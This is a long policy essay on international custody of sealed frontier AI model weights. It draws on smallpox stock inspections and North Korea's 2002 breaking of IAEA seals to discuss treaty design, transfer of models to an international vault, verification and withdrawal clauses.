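Suppose officials with a valid order tell the staff of a national vault to decrypt the model. Camera footage and broken seals would provide evidence of the decryption, and inspectors would report a breach of the treaty. But the staff would have obeyed their country's law, and refusing might have been a crime. An international custodian would ask its host country for immunity from such orders, which a private company does not have against its own government.

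Signing a treaty may not be enough to change this in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country internationally, but its courts cannot enforce them unless Congress passes a statute implementing them. Negotiators would therefore want each party to write the seal into its own law before any developer deposited a model. The American statute would have to exempt sealed weights from orders under the Defense Production Act, bar the government from requisitioning them, and license the inspectors' work in advance so that an export letter could not stop it.

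Such a statute would restrain officials more than it would restrain Congress, which can override a treaty with a later law. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires that treaties be implemented without harming sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Without a specific exception, a ministry could cite that provision to justify opening the vault in a crisis, when a rival would most want it to stay shut.

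Secrecy is another problem. Lutnick's letter was confidential, and its text became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 began with a request, and Rozenshtein observed that in the Pentagon dispute Hegseth needed only a credible threat to change a company's behaviour. A statute could declare any order concerning a sealed model void until the international body had received a copy, but it could do less about informal requests or threats.

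### Why a fast-acting state may be useful

Defenders of national custody can also cite the June suspension in their favour. A developer, too, might want to break a seal, perhaps because a competitor was gaining on it or its investors had lost patience. Its home state has police, courts and officials who know the company, and the US government took only hours to get Anthropic to take down a product used around the world. The council in the MIRI draft could hardly act as fast, because either government can block a decision.

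This is an advantage, but the power Lutnick used would not stop every breach. If an American company unlocked its own weights and ran them in the United States for American staff, it would export nothing. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A letter also works best on a company that intends to obey, and it does nothing about an employee who has already copied the weights.

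The state would need a direct legal power to keep a vault shut, and a rival would want assurance that the same officials could not have it opened just as quickly. The implementing statute could let an order to keep a model sealed take effect at once, but require notice to the international body, a waiting period and the consent of the other parties for an order to unseal one. A determined government might still break its own law, but a developer that refused to open the vault would then have a legal defence.

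## Smallpox virus kept in two national laboratories

Smallpox virus is one long-running example of national custody under international inspection. Since the 1980s, the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have held the world's declared stocks in two government laboratories. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) visit both.

Smallpox killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it and an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). A worldwide vaccination campaign stopped its spread in the 1970s, and WHO's member states declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories still had frozen samples of the virus, variola, which can infect people if thawed correctly.

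### Two holders and no settled owner

In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, endorsed a plan to keep the virus in fewer places, and by the mid-1980s WHO had gathered all known stocks into two centres, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999). The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a state research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. The South China Morning Post describes VECTOR as a Soviet-era biological weapons facility.

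Each laboratory holds its own stock and is responsible for it. After inspecting the Atlanta laboratory in 2017, WHO (2018) stated that its report placed no responsibility on WHO and that the CDC remained responsible for storing the virus safely.

Other countries' authorities contributed virus to the two collections, and nobody seems to have settled whether they gave up ownership by doing so. In 1999 a WHO expert committee recommended that, if the Assembly confirmed a plan to destroy the stocks, these authorities "should be advised" of it. The committee did not recommend asking their permission, so it probably did not think they had a veto. It did not say whether the United States and Russia had one.

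This vagueness has done little harm, perhaps because nobody expects to get a vial back. But a developer that deposits a model worth billions of dollars will expect to get it back, so a treaty on weights would have to record who owns each file and who may ask for its return.

### Who approves the research

Scientists at both centres still work with live virus, so the stocks are not sealed the way negotiators might want AI models to be. An advisory committee that WHO set up in 1999 oversees all such research. It also oversees the inspections and the distribution of viral DNA to other laboratories, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A scientific subcommittee considers individual proposals. At the committee's 2014 meeting, WHO reported that every live-virus proposal the subcommittee had approved for 2013–14 was a request to extend existing work.

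Although WHO publicly describes its role as advisory, it can grant or refuse permission for a study, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025). But WHO does not control access to either freezer, so it could not physically stop a laboratory that went ahead after a refusal. The laboratory's government might face embarrassment once the news got out.

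A similar committee could approve limited work on retained models, such as testing whether a new safety technique works on them. It could also require researchers to show that a model below the cap would not be adequate for their work. This would resemble the smallpox committee's November 2024 recommendation that researchers developing diagnostic tests use as little live virus as possible (WHO, *Progress reports*, 2025). The approval requirement would be harder to bypass if the international body also held a share of the key to the weights.

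### What inspectors examine

A 2007 World Health Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and publish the reports, after removing sensitive scientific and security details. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually visit during a laboratory's annual maintenance shutdown, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus.

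In 2017 the inspectors spent five days in Atlanta, including one day on the high-containment laboratory, its mechanical systems, the specimen store and an isolation hospital for exposed staff. Only two members of the team could enter the long-term store. The inspectors also read logbooks and training records, checked how the CDC had decontaminated the laboratory, and chose a past transfer of material to watch on archived video.

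Most of the inspectors' findings concerned safety. For example, the couplings on the air hoses of protective suits had repeatedly trapped workers' gloves, and the CDC was replacing them. Trainers had not consistently signed the training records. WHO grades such findings by urgency. None in 2017 needed immediate correction, but the CDC had 30 days to propose a plan for addressing them. Because the laboratory was closed, the inspectors saw no one working with the virus.

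UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reports that one WHO team considered VECTOR safe for smallpox work as long as staff strictly applied the current procedures. Inspectors visit every two years, during a shutdown, so they can check that good procedures exist but see little of how staff follow them.

The inspectors also looked at the inventory, which the CDC kept in a restricted database that automatically recorded changes. But US federal regulators did the yearly verification, so WHO relied partly on the US government to confirm that the government's own laboratory had accurate records.

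Negotiators could copy the 2017 inspection's use of observers from the other laboratory almost unchanged. Two representatives of the Russian laboratory attended, but had to leave for the inspectors' private discussions and the presentation of the results. CDC staff have also taken part in inspections of the Russian stock, according to a letter from 20 US senators published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Staff from a Chinese vault could observe inspections of an American one on the same terms. They would know where such a vault is weak, and they would have an incentive to behave reasonably because Americans would later visit their vault.

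The timetable would suit weights much less well. A worn filter can wait for a planned visit, but someone could copy a model in minutes and have up to two years before the inspectors returned. The reports are also slow to appear. WHO issued its report on the May 2017 inspection in April 2018. Its report on the May 2022 visit to Atlanta has a 2024 reference number (WHO (2024)), which suggests that publication took more than a year and a half.

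### Visits during a war and after a withdrawal

WHO has not always kept to its two-year inspection schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits since 2009, eight to the CDC and seven to VECTOR. None took place at the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022, or at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic probably caused much of the delay.

Both laboratories had accidents during these gaps between inspections. An explosion and fire hit VECTOR in September 2019, and Russia said there was no threat of contamination. WHO's inspectors did not return for another four years. In Atlanta, a freezer for the smallpox collection was out of order for four months in 2021, according to a WHO committee report copied in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, a post on the FluTrackers forum. WHO knew about the freezer because the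 CDC told it. In each case outsiders depended on the custodian's account, much as they would if the operator of a national vault for AI weights reported a broken seal between inspections.

The visits resumed even though relations were very poor after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. WHO inspected VECTOR in October 2023 and again in November 2025.

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO, and a week later the CDC received orders to end all collaboration with it. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warned that the United States needed to be a member to inspect the Russian laboratory. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In March the 20 senators asked the government whether it still recognised WHO's authority over smallpox inspections, and whether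 CDC staff could still join inspections in Russia.

The US government admitted WHO's inspectors to Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May, although it had left the organisation three months earlier. WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors found nothing requiring immediate correction, identified some improvements and asked for a follow-up plan.

Reciprocity probably helps explain this. As the senators pointed out, if the Americans had shut their laboratory to WHO, Russia would have had an excuse to do the same. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has twice inspected the CDC's stock, said in a news report reproduced by Talk With Rattan that cooperation lowers suspicion of illicit work by keeping people talking. A treaty that put sealed models in both the United States and China would give each government a similar reason to keep admitting inspectors.

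But the inspectors ask for little that either government would object to. They announce their visits, look mainly at safety and let the government remove security details before publication. Asking to watch a developer decrypt its best model would be much more intrusive. It is also too early to say how the American withdrawal will affect inspections. On a two-year schedule, the next visit to VECTOR is due in late 2027. It will be the first since the United States left, and Russia might refuse American observers.

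### The destruction dates that passed

WHO did not originally intend the two laboratories to keep the virus indefinitely. A committee recommended destroying it in 1986, and a successor committee proposed in 1990 a deadline of 31 December 1993. Scientists objected, and according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, pressure from the United States and other developed countries pushed the deadline back. In 1994 the committee proposed a new deadline of 30 June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board postponed discussing it.

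In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the virus on 30 June 1999, provided that it took a further decision to go ahead. WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998 to see whether they agreed. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. When the expert committee met in January 1999, five of its nine members wanted destruction by June, two wanted it eventually, with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep the virus.

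In May 1999 the Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep their stocks for research until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date. It ordered a major review of the research for 2010, and in 2011, after discussing the results, it reaffirmed its earlier decisions, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The stocks stayed where they were, and in 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research and planned its next review for no later than 2029, more than 35 years after the first deadline.

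Members of the 1999 committee who favoured destroying the virus accepted that it might still yield useful knowledge, but worried more about its release. *Smallpox Vials Discovered in Lab Storage Room, CDC Says*, an NBC report, notes that people born since eradication have no immunity. The whole committee agreed to keep killed virus and cloned pieces of the virus's DNA, so some research could have continued if the live stocks had been destroyed.

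The members who wanted to keep the live virus did not want to rule out discoveries that nobody could yet foresee. Later events give them some support. The United States approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, and Russia approved another, NIOCH-14, in 2022. Doctors have also used drugs from WHO's smallpox programme against mpox, a related disease, though the benefit is not fully proven. WHO reported in April 2025 that trials of tecovirimat for mpox were still under way and that resistance had appeared in rare cases during long treatment.

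The procedure favoured the laboratories that already had the virus. They could keep it as long as its destruction was postponed, whereas destroying it required a new decision from the Assembly and then action by two governments. A large majority of the states that answered the survey could not bring that about.

States without frontier developers could end up in the same position under a treaty that sealed models "temporarily". Negotiators could prevent this by reversing the default, so that the custodian must destroy a model after, say, ten years unless the parties agree to extend its storage. The states that deposited models might object, because a rival could refuse an extension just to destroy a valuable model. Negotiators should still choose the default deliberately, since it may decide what happens whenever the parties disagree.

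### Six vials in a storage room

On 1 July 2014, US government employees found old vials labelled "variola" in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They were preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. The NIH reported the discovery to the CDC. Under the international agreement, only the laboratories in Atlanta and Koltsovo may keep smallpox virus.

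The 12 cardboard boxes held six smallpox vials along with other pathogens. The most detailed account, Haslam's *The FBI’s Hunt for Missing Ebola Samples at Fort Detrick*, appeared in a personal newsletter, so it deserves some caution. According to Haslam, an FDA scientist sealed the boxes in a larger container and carried them by hand across the campus to a more secure laboratory. A joint CDC and FBI team began an inventory six days later. The FDA destroyed 32 of the other samples and sent 279 to a Department of Homeland Security laboratory. The smallpox vials went to the CDC, where tests showed that virus from two of the six could still grow. The CDC planned to destroy all six in front of WHO witnesses.

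The material probably dated from between 1946 and 1964, so it had survived both the eradication of the disease and the effort to gather every stock into two places. As far as anyone knows, no one hid it deliberately. Haslam reports that D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, was not surprised, because virologists often lose track of specimens.

In 1999 WHO's committee recommended asking all member states to reconfirm that they held no smallpox virus. An American official who answered in good faith that all of the country's stock was in Atlanta would have been wrong. A developer that forgot about a backup of its weights could make the same mistake. An engineer who expects punishment may keep quiet about the extra copy, so a treaty should let developers correct honest mistakes in their declarations without penalty and specify what to do with the copy.

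Deliberate concealment is a separate problem. Talk With Rattan reports that a US intelligence assessment concluded that Russia probably hides some smallpox virus for military use. WHO's inspections could neither confirm nor refute this, because they cover only the declared sites. The arrangement has lasted about 40 years without anyone having to prove that no other stock exists. Proving this would be as hard for virus as for weights.

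### Growing, building and copying

Smallpox virus, like a computer file and unlike gold, can be stolen without a noticeable loss from the stock. Someone could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and a count of the vials would not reveal the theft. But growing smallpox takes living cells, trained people and a laboratory that protects them from infection, none of which is needed to copy weights.

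Scientists may no longer need stored virus to obtain smallpox. WHO's committee anticipated this in 1999, when it wanted a ban on the chemical synthesis of smallpox DNA. It also noted that many laboratories held killed virus or preserved tissue from which scientists could recover fragments of that DNA. In 2018 Evans, the virologist who had inspected the CDC, and two colleagues reported reconstructing horsepox, a related virus, from manufactured DNA. A skilled laboratory could in principle do the same with smallpox, so guarding the two stocks offers less protection than it did in the 1980s.

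The AI equivalent of synthesizing the virus is training a similar model from scratch. A working cap would make that difficult, so stored copies would matter more for AI than they now do for smallpox, at least until better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Distilled models are the equivalent of the DNA fragments. Engineers make them by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which reproduces some of the larger model's abilities without its weights. Rules that covered only the original weights would not apply to these smaller models.

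States can also tolerate doubts about hidden smallpox because they have a vaccine, and in 1999 WHO's committee recommended that they keep their vaccine stocks. No single defence would work against every use of a stolen model. If the main danger were cyberattacks, defenders could use the time gained by sealing the weights to repair vulnerable software, as the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were doing with Mythos. If a model could help a laboratory design a new weapon, there might be no defence to prepare in advance, and a hidden copy would matter far more.

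## North Korea's sealed nuclear fuel

Unlike the United States and Russia, which have kept readmitting the smallpox inspectors, North Korea expelled the inspectors guarding its nuclear fuel. The IAEA had monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods there for eight years, most of them eventually in sealed steel containers. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, and by New Year the inspectors had left.

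Spent fuel is uranium that has been in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium. Before a state can use the fuel to make a bomb, it must separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

### Eight thousand rods in steel containers

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept IAEA inspections. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA concluded that it had separated more. North Korea then refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites. In May and June 1994 it emptied its small reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out the fuel's history.

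The United States and North Korea defused the crisis in October 1994 with a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle the reactor and the reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The spent fuel would eventually leave the country, according to Alvarez (2003), who was on the first official US delegation to Yongbyon.

The delegation found most of the rods in a murky pool about the size of a back-garden swimming pool. Their metal casings were corroding, and exposed uranium could catch fire in air. Alvarez describes how workers brushed and rinsed each rod under water and put it in a stainless-steel tube. They added an inert gas to limit hydrogen build-up, then closed the tube and tagged it for the IAEA. The work cost about $20 million.

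Work to seal the fuel rods in containers began in April 1996 and was about 90 per cent complete by August 1997, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1997). In April 1998, with 97 per cent of the rods in containers, North Korea had the work suspended. The IAEA's 1998 report under the same title adds that North Korea tied completion to progress on the Agreed Framework and said the only alternative for the remaining rods was to reprocess them. The teams finished two years later. The host of a model vault could bargain over maintenance in the same way, for example by blocking the replacement of a failing drive until the host got something in return.

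Cameras monitored the pool around the clock, and at least two inspectors lived at the site. But North Korea never let the inspectors measure how much plutonium the rods contained, as the IAEA's 2000 report in the same series confirms. The agency could therefore account for the containers but had to estimate how much plutonium they held. For AI weights, a hash would at least identify the exact file.

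### Ten days in December

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives a day-by-day account of how the freeze ended. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and said it would otherwise act alone. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place and proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

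On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut every seal at the fuel pond and disabled all the cameras there. Over the following two days it did much the same at the plants for making and reprocessing fuel. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. The last two were due to leave on 31 December, and the IAEA reported that the inspectors took the cut seals with them.

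On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had given notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. It apparently considered that only one day of the notice period remained.

### An alarm that sounded once

The seals and cameras clearly succeeded in two ways. While they were in place, the IAEA could establish that North Korea was not reprocessing the rods. When North Korea interfered with them, other governments knew almost immediately. The IAEA (2002) issued a public warning on the day North Korea opened the pond, so no government had to guess from satellite pictures what had happened.

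But the inspectors had no means of stopping North Korea, and little information came out once they had left. PBS (2002) reported that by 24 December an IAEA spokesman could not say whether anyone had disturbed the rods. A month later, an introduction to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) said only that North Korea "may be moving" them by truck. In April North Korea claimed to be reprocessing them, but Alvarez quotes a senior US official who thought in early May that this was a bluff. North Korea later announced that it had finished by the end of June. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) stated that the agency still could not confirm how much plutonium North Korea had obtained.

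A national vault for weights would have the same weakness. If the host expelled the inspectors, other governments would know that it could now open the vault, but not how many copies of the weights it had made or where it had sent them.

North Korea later repeated the sequence. It readmitted the IAEA in July 2007, under a new deal with the United States and four other countries, and inspectors sealed the site again. On 14 April 2009 it told them to leave, and they left two days later. On 25 April it said reprocessing had resumed. A state that has broken a seal and later wants to rejoin a treaty can offer to restore the seal, but other members may reasonably want a stronger safeguard the second time.

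### Six months or a few minutes

Alvarez estimated that the rods contained enough plutonium for "possibly five or six" weapons. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quoted Joe Biden, then a senator, as saying that North Korea could build four or five more weapons within months if it began reprocessing.

Experts disagreed about how long the extraction would take. Some cited by the Los Angeles Times thought weeks would be enough, while Alvarez expected several months to a year or more. Workers first had to check and repair the equipment and do trial runs, in a plant that had barely started up before the freeze. They then had to chop up the rods, dissolve them in nitric acid and extract the plutonium with solvents. If North Korea's account is true, it finished the work about six months after cutting the seals. It carried out its first nuclear test more than three years later, in October 2006.

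Other governments used this time poorly. The IAEA's board demanded cooperation on 6 January and referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February. On 9 April, 108 days after North Korea opened the pond, the Council expressed "concern", according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Six-nation talks began in August, after North Korea said it had finished. China, Russia and the United States all had vetoes in the Council and may have had good reasons for caution, but six months' warning is of little use if governments spend most of it agreeing on a statement.

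A host that had both the sealed weights and the key could decrypt and copy the weights in minutes. The closest equivalent at Yongbyon was a small amount of plutonium oxide powder under seal at the reprocessing plant. North Korea had separated the plutonium before the freeze, so the slow step was already done when it broke the seal. Sealed weights are similar because the slow step, training the model, is also already done.

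North Korea also announced its intentions by letter nine days before it cut the first seals, because it was in a public quarrel and wanted the other side to notice. A government that only wanted to use a sealed model would have no reason to give warning.

### Putting the delay back

Holding the decryption key abroad could restore the delay, because a host that broke into the vault still could not read the weights. The delay would last as long as the foreign keyholders refused to help and no one broke the encryption.

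Cryptographers have also designed puzzles that a computer can solve only through a long chain of calculations. Each step depends on the one before, so extra computers do not help. A key locked inside such a puzzle could take months to recover, much as the plutonium did. But the host could start solving the puzzle as soon as it had a copy, so inspectors would have to keep the puzzle under seal as well. Faster chips would also shorten the wait by an amount nobody could predict exactly.

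Limiting the host's chips would delay large-scale use, because a departing state with no big data centre available would have to build one. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre at 12 months, compared with about four months for the quickest frontier build so far. That is close to the time reprocessing took. However, the limit would not protect against a single copy running on a small cluster. It would also work only if, when the dispute began, the chips were already in another country or other members could disable them remotely. A government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to ship its chips abroad to comply with a treaty.

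The Agreed Framework's plan to remove the fuel from North Korea would have worked better than any of these, but the rods were still there when the deal collapsed. Removing weights is harder, because the holder can hand over the drive and keep a copy.

### Who broke the bargain

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Enriched uranium can be used to make a bomb without the fuel rods. The United States and its allies said the programme violated both the Agreed Framework and the NPT. The consortium building the power reactors then suspended oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. North Korea cited the suspension as its reason for ending the freeze. In 2003 it disputed the American account of the admission.

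Alvarez thinks the Bush administration made the mistake, and that the United States took the first step towards ending the deal when the oil deliveries stopped. He says Western newspapers had reported on the enrichment work since at least 1999, and that the Agreed Framework already provided for inspections that would have covered it. The power reactors were also late. The target date for completing the first was 2003, but builders did not pour its concrete until August 2002.

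Later evidence supports part of the American case. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that North Korea had very probably made the uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment centrifuges run on, in a cylinder that Libya imported in February 2001. North Korea therefore probably had an undeclared plant for making it by then. This makes it likely that North Korea was hiding relevant work well before the oil stopped, though it doesn't prove that the country was enriching uranium in 2002. Alvarez may still be right that keeping the deal alive would have been wiser, because the rods were under seal and the centrifuges were probably years from producing a weapon.

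The dispute over oil and centrifuges spread to the fuel rods because the IAEA and North Korea had never agreed on why the rods were sealed. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement bound North Korea regardless of any deal with Washington. North Korea had insisted since the 1990s that it accepted monitoring of the freeze only as part of its deal with Washington. A treaty that offered chips or trade in exchange for sealing models would carry the same risk, since a dispute over a late shipment could become a reason to unseal them.

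### What a withdrawal clause should say

Finke would allow a state to leave an AI agreement because of extraordinary events. His main example is a country outside the agreement that is about to catch up with the members. He notes that members of a treaty can disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate, and gives North Korea's as an example, but he does not say how to handle such a dispute. He also does not discuss sealed models. Negotiators would have to add terms for disputed withdrawals and for sealed models, and they could draw several from North Korea's departure.

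A state that withdraws from an AI treaty should still have to keep its sealed models sealed. Under the NPT, a state's full safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, and the IAEA has no power to decide whether a state has left. ElBaradei told the agency's board in July 2003 that its responsibilities in North Korea were therefore uncertain. If North Korea was still a member, the agency had to inspect everything. If it was not, a 1977 agreement applied, which covered two research facilities but not the fuel rods. The treaty's members never settled the matter, and the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) still quotes his statement. The 1977 agreement is a useful precedent because it was tied to particular facilities rather than to NPT membership. Negotiators could write a separate custody agreement for each AI model, which would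 remain in force until the parties agreed to release the model.

The clause should also keep the seals, cameras and inspectors in place throughout the notice period. Finke's four months would give the other members no time to prepare if the departing state could open its vault on the first day. If a state suspends its notice and later decides to leave after all, the full period should start again, so that no state can leave overnight as North Korea claimed to.

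Negotiators would have to decide what happens to the model when the notice expires. Destroying it or moving it to another member would protect those who stay, but few governments would agree to give up a valuable model. They might accept a rule that lets every member unseal its models on the day the departing state may unseal its own. This would remove the head start, though it would probably end the arrangement. The clause should also cover the expiry of the agreement itself, because Finke's lasts five years and may end if its members cannot agree on what comes next.

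Someone must also have the authority to rule on a disputed withdrawal, and the model must stay sealed until they do. Carlson, in a report for the website 38 North, points out that the parties to an agreement decide how broad the IAEA's powers to verify it are. The parties to a custody agreement could give the custodian the power to declare a breach, and agree beforehand on penalties that take effect without another vote.

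Withdrawal during war needs its own rule, since a government at war would be under the most pressure to use everything it has. Finke notes that under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. The same rule for sealed models might not stop a desperate government from opening the vault, but that government could not then claim it had lawfully left the treaty first.

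## Proposals to hand the strongest models to one international body

North Korea could cut the IAEA's seals at any time because the fuel rods were on its own territory. States could avoid this problem with AI weights by moving them to a body that belongs to no single country. Two proposals from 2023 come close. One would create a single international laboratory for advanced AI, and the other would ban everyone from possessing models above a cap. Neither explains how a developer would transfer an existing model to an international vault.

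### One laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside the consortium, the same limit as in the MIRI draft. Each member would make its cloud-computing companies block runs above the limit, and the members would check on one another.

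These researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest current models, such as GPT-4, to look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would try to match existing models with something provably safe and then expand slowly, rather than build the most powerful model they could. If they could not prove that a system was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence.

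The proposal contains nothing more about existing models. OpenAI owned GPT-4, so the consortium would have needed either GPT-4's weights or a comparable model of its own. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say which, or whether OpenAI could have kept a copy. They also do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan or what rules would enforce the ban.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combines the consortium with a global training cap that would not apply to it. The paper also proposes a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a dangerous training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would practise it every few months, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Using the switch would mostly involve an official contacting a developer or its computing provider, much as Howard Lutnick contacted Anthropic about Fable in June 2026. This can stop the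 public from using a model, but the developer still has the weights.

### A treaty that bans possession

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a separate draft treaty, would affect existing models much more. It would have states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers both military and civilian systems, with no exception for models that predate the treaty. Taken literally, it would require developers to destroy their strongest models.

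It would also prevent them from depositing the models anywhere, because the same article forbids transfers, including to an international agency. If the agency's host country had joined the treaty, that country would also have to ban possession of the model on its territory.

Another problem is that the treaty takes effect before the agency exists. It enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, when members have only promised to negotiate the agency's creation in good faith. The agency would later study very powerful AI, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. By then, members that had obeyed the treaty would already have destroyed the models the agency might most want to study.

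The number of banned models would also grow. Members would review the limit at least once a year, and Miotti expects them to lower it as better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal at first, but if members later halved the limit, its owner could no longer keep it. An international vault would therefore have to accept new deposits for years.

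A short amendment could fix most of this by letting developers transfer models to the agency and letting the agency possess them only for storage. Until the agency opened, inspectors could seal the weights at the developer's site. The amendment would also have to cover withdrawal, since Miotti's treaty lets a state leave six months after giving notice, and a departing state would probably ask for its models back.

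### What a transfer would involve

Delivery is the simplest step. Even a 2-terabyte model and twenty saved stages of its training, 42 terabytes in all, would fit on a few hard drives. The developer would encrypt the files in front of observers, and couriers from its own country, a rival state and the international body would carry the drives together, so the vault would never need a network connection. The decryption key should travel separately, with an export licence if US law requires one.

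Staff at the vault would then check that each file's hash matched the one recorded before the journey. Inspectors would still have to carry out the earlier test, in which they watch the model run, at the developer's site. The developer should also deposit the software and instructions needed to run the model. Otherwise members might agree to release the model ten years later and find that nobody could make it work.

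Next, the developer would have to delete its own copies and shut down any product that used the model. Inspectors can verify the deletion only on machines they know about. The treaty would also have to say which models built from the deposited one count as copies. Otherwise OpenAI, for example, could deposit the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, keep later versions of GPT-6 built on it, and give up very little.

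Neither proposal says who would compensate the developer. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s at half their rated speed would take roughly 56 million chip-hours, or about $112 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries, failed experiments and lost sales. A developer would probably demand far more, and the members might offer less because the model would be sealed. The members could pay in instalments over ten years and stop if a hidden copy turned up. This would give the company's owners a reason to delete every copy, but would do little to restrain a government that had secretly taken one.

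Hausenloy and colleagues say that members would share the benefits of the consortium's work, starting with scientific advances such as new medical treatments. But these benefits would go to states, and a company's shareholders would still want money.

An international body that only stores weights would need a few secure rooms, spare drives and a small staff. A research laboratory like MAGIC would also need a large data centre and many scientists, and it would have to decrypt the models to work on them.

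### What moving the weights would gain

If every developer handed over its only copy of the weights, no government could get ahead of the others by using weights stored at home. But members could rarely be sure that developers had kept no copies. If ten developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of having deleted every other copy, the chance that all ten had done so would be only about 60 per cent.

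A hidden copy would also give its owner a bigger advantage than under national custody. If China kept a copy of a model it had deposited, the United States could not respond by unsealing its own models, because they would be in the international vault too. The treaty would therefore need a quick way to return models to the other members once the body had proved a breach.

A single site is easier to inspect because the body's staff would be there every day and would not need a depositor's permission to check a seal. But they would be guarding only the deposited files. Inspectors looking for hidden copies would still have to search data centres and government buildings in every member country.

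If a search found a suspected copy of a model, an international body with custody of the original could decrypt it with its members' consent and compare the two files weight by weight. Unlike a hash check, this would identify even a lightly altered copy, so the copy's holder could not claim to have trained it independently.

The best argument for a transfer is that a depositor could take its model back without permission only by sending soldiers or spies into another country to break into a treaty organisation's building. This protects the other members against a government that honestly deletes its own copies and later changes its mind, but not against one that cheats from the start by hiding a copy, which it can load without going near the vault. North Korea's record probably includes both kinds of behaviour.

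### The sovereignty objections

The Trump administration has rejected much weaker forms of international control than custody of the models. In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were then about to ask the UN for international oversight (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*).

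Trump also sees these models as a strategic asset. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States led China "by a lot". Someone who believes this would see depositing the best American models with an international body as giving up the lead.

Supporters of a transfer can reply that China would deposit its best models too, and that the cap would stop both countries from training replacements. But if the United States is as far ahead as Trump says, it would give up more than China. Negotiators might offer to return each model once the cap had risen above it, which would preserve some of the American lead, but this would reassure Washington only to the extent that it trusted the international body.

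The next objection concerns trade secrets. A model's files reveal its size and internal design, and the accompanying software may show rivals how to run it cheaply. Scher and colleagues seem to share this concern, since the MIRI draft requires the owner's consent for access. Hausenloy and colleagues fear that a leaked technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make today's largest models much stronger, so they would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. The risk is smaller in a vault that only stores models, because its staff would handle encrypted files without needing to see the weights.

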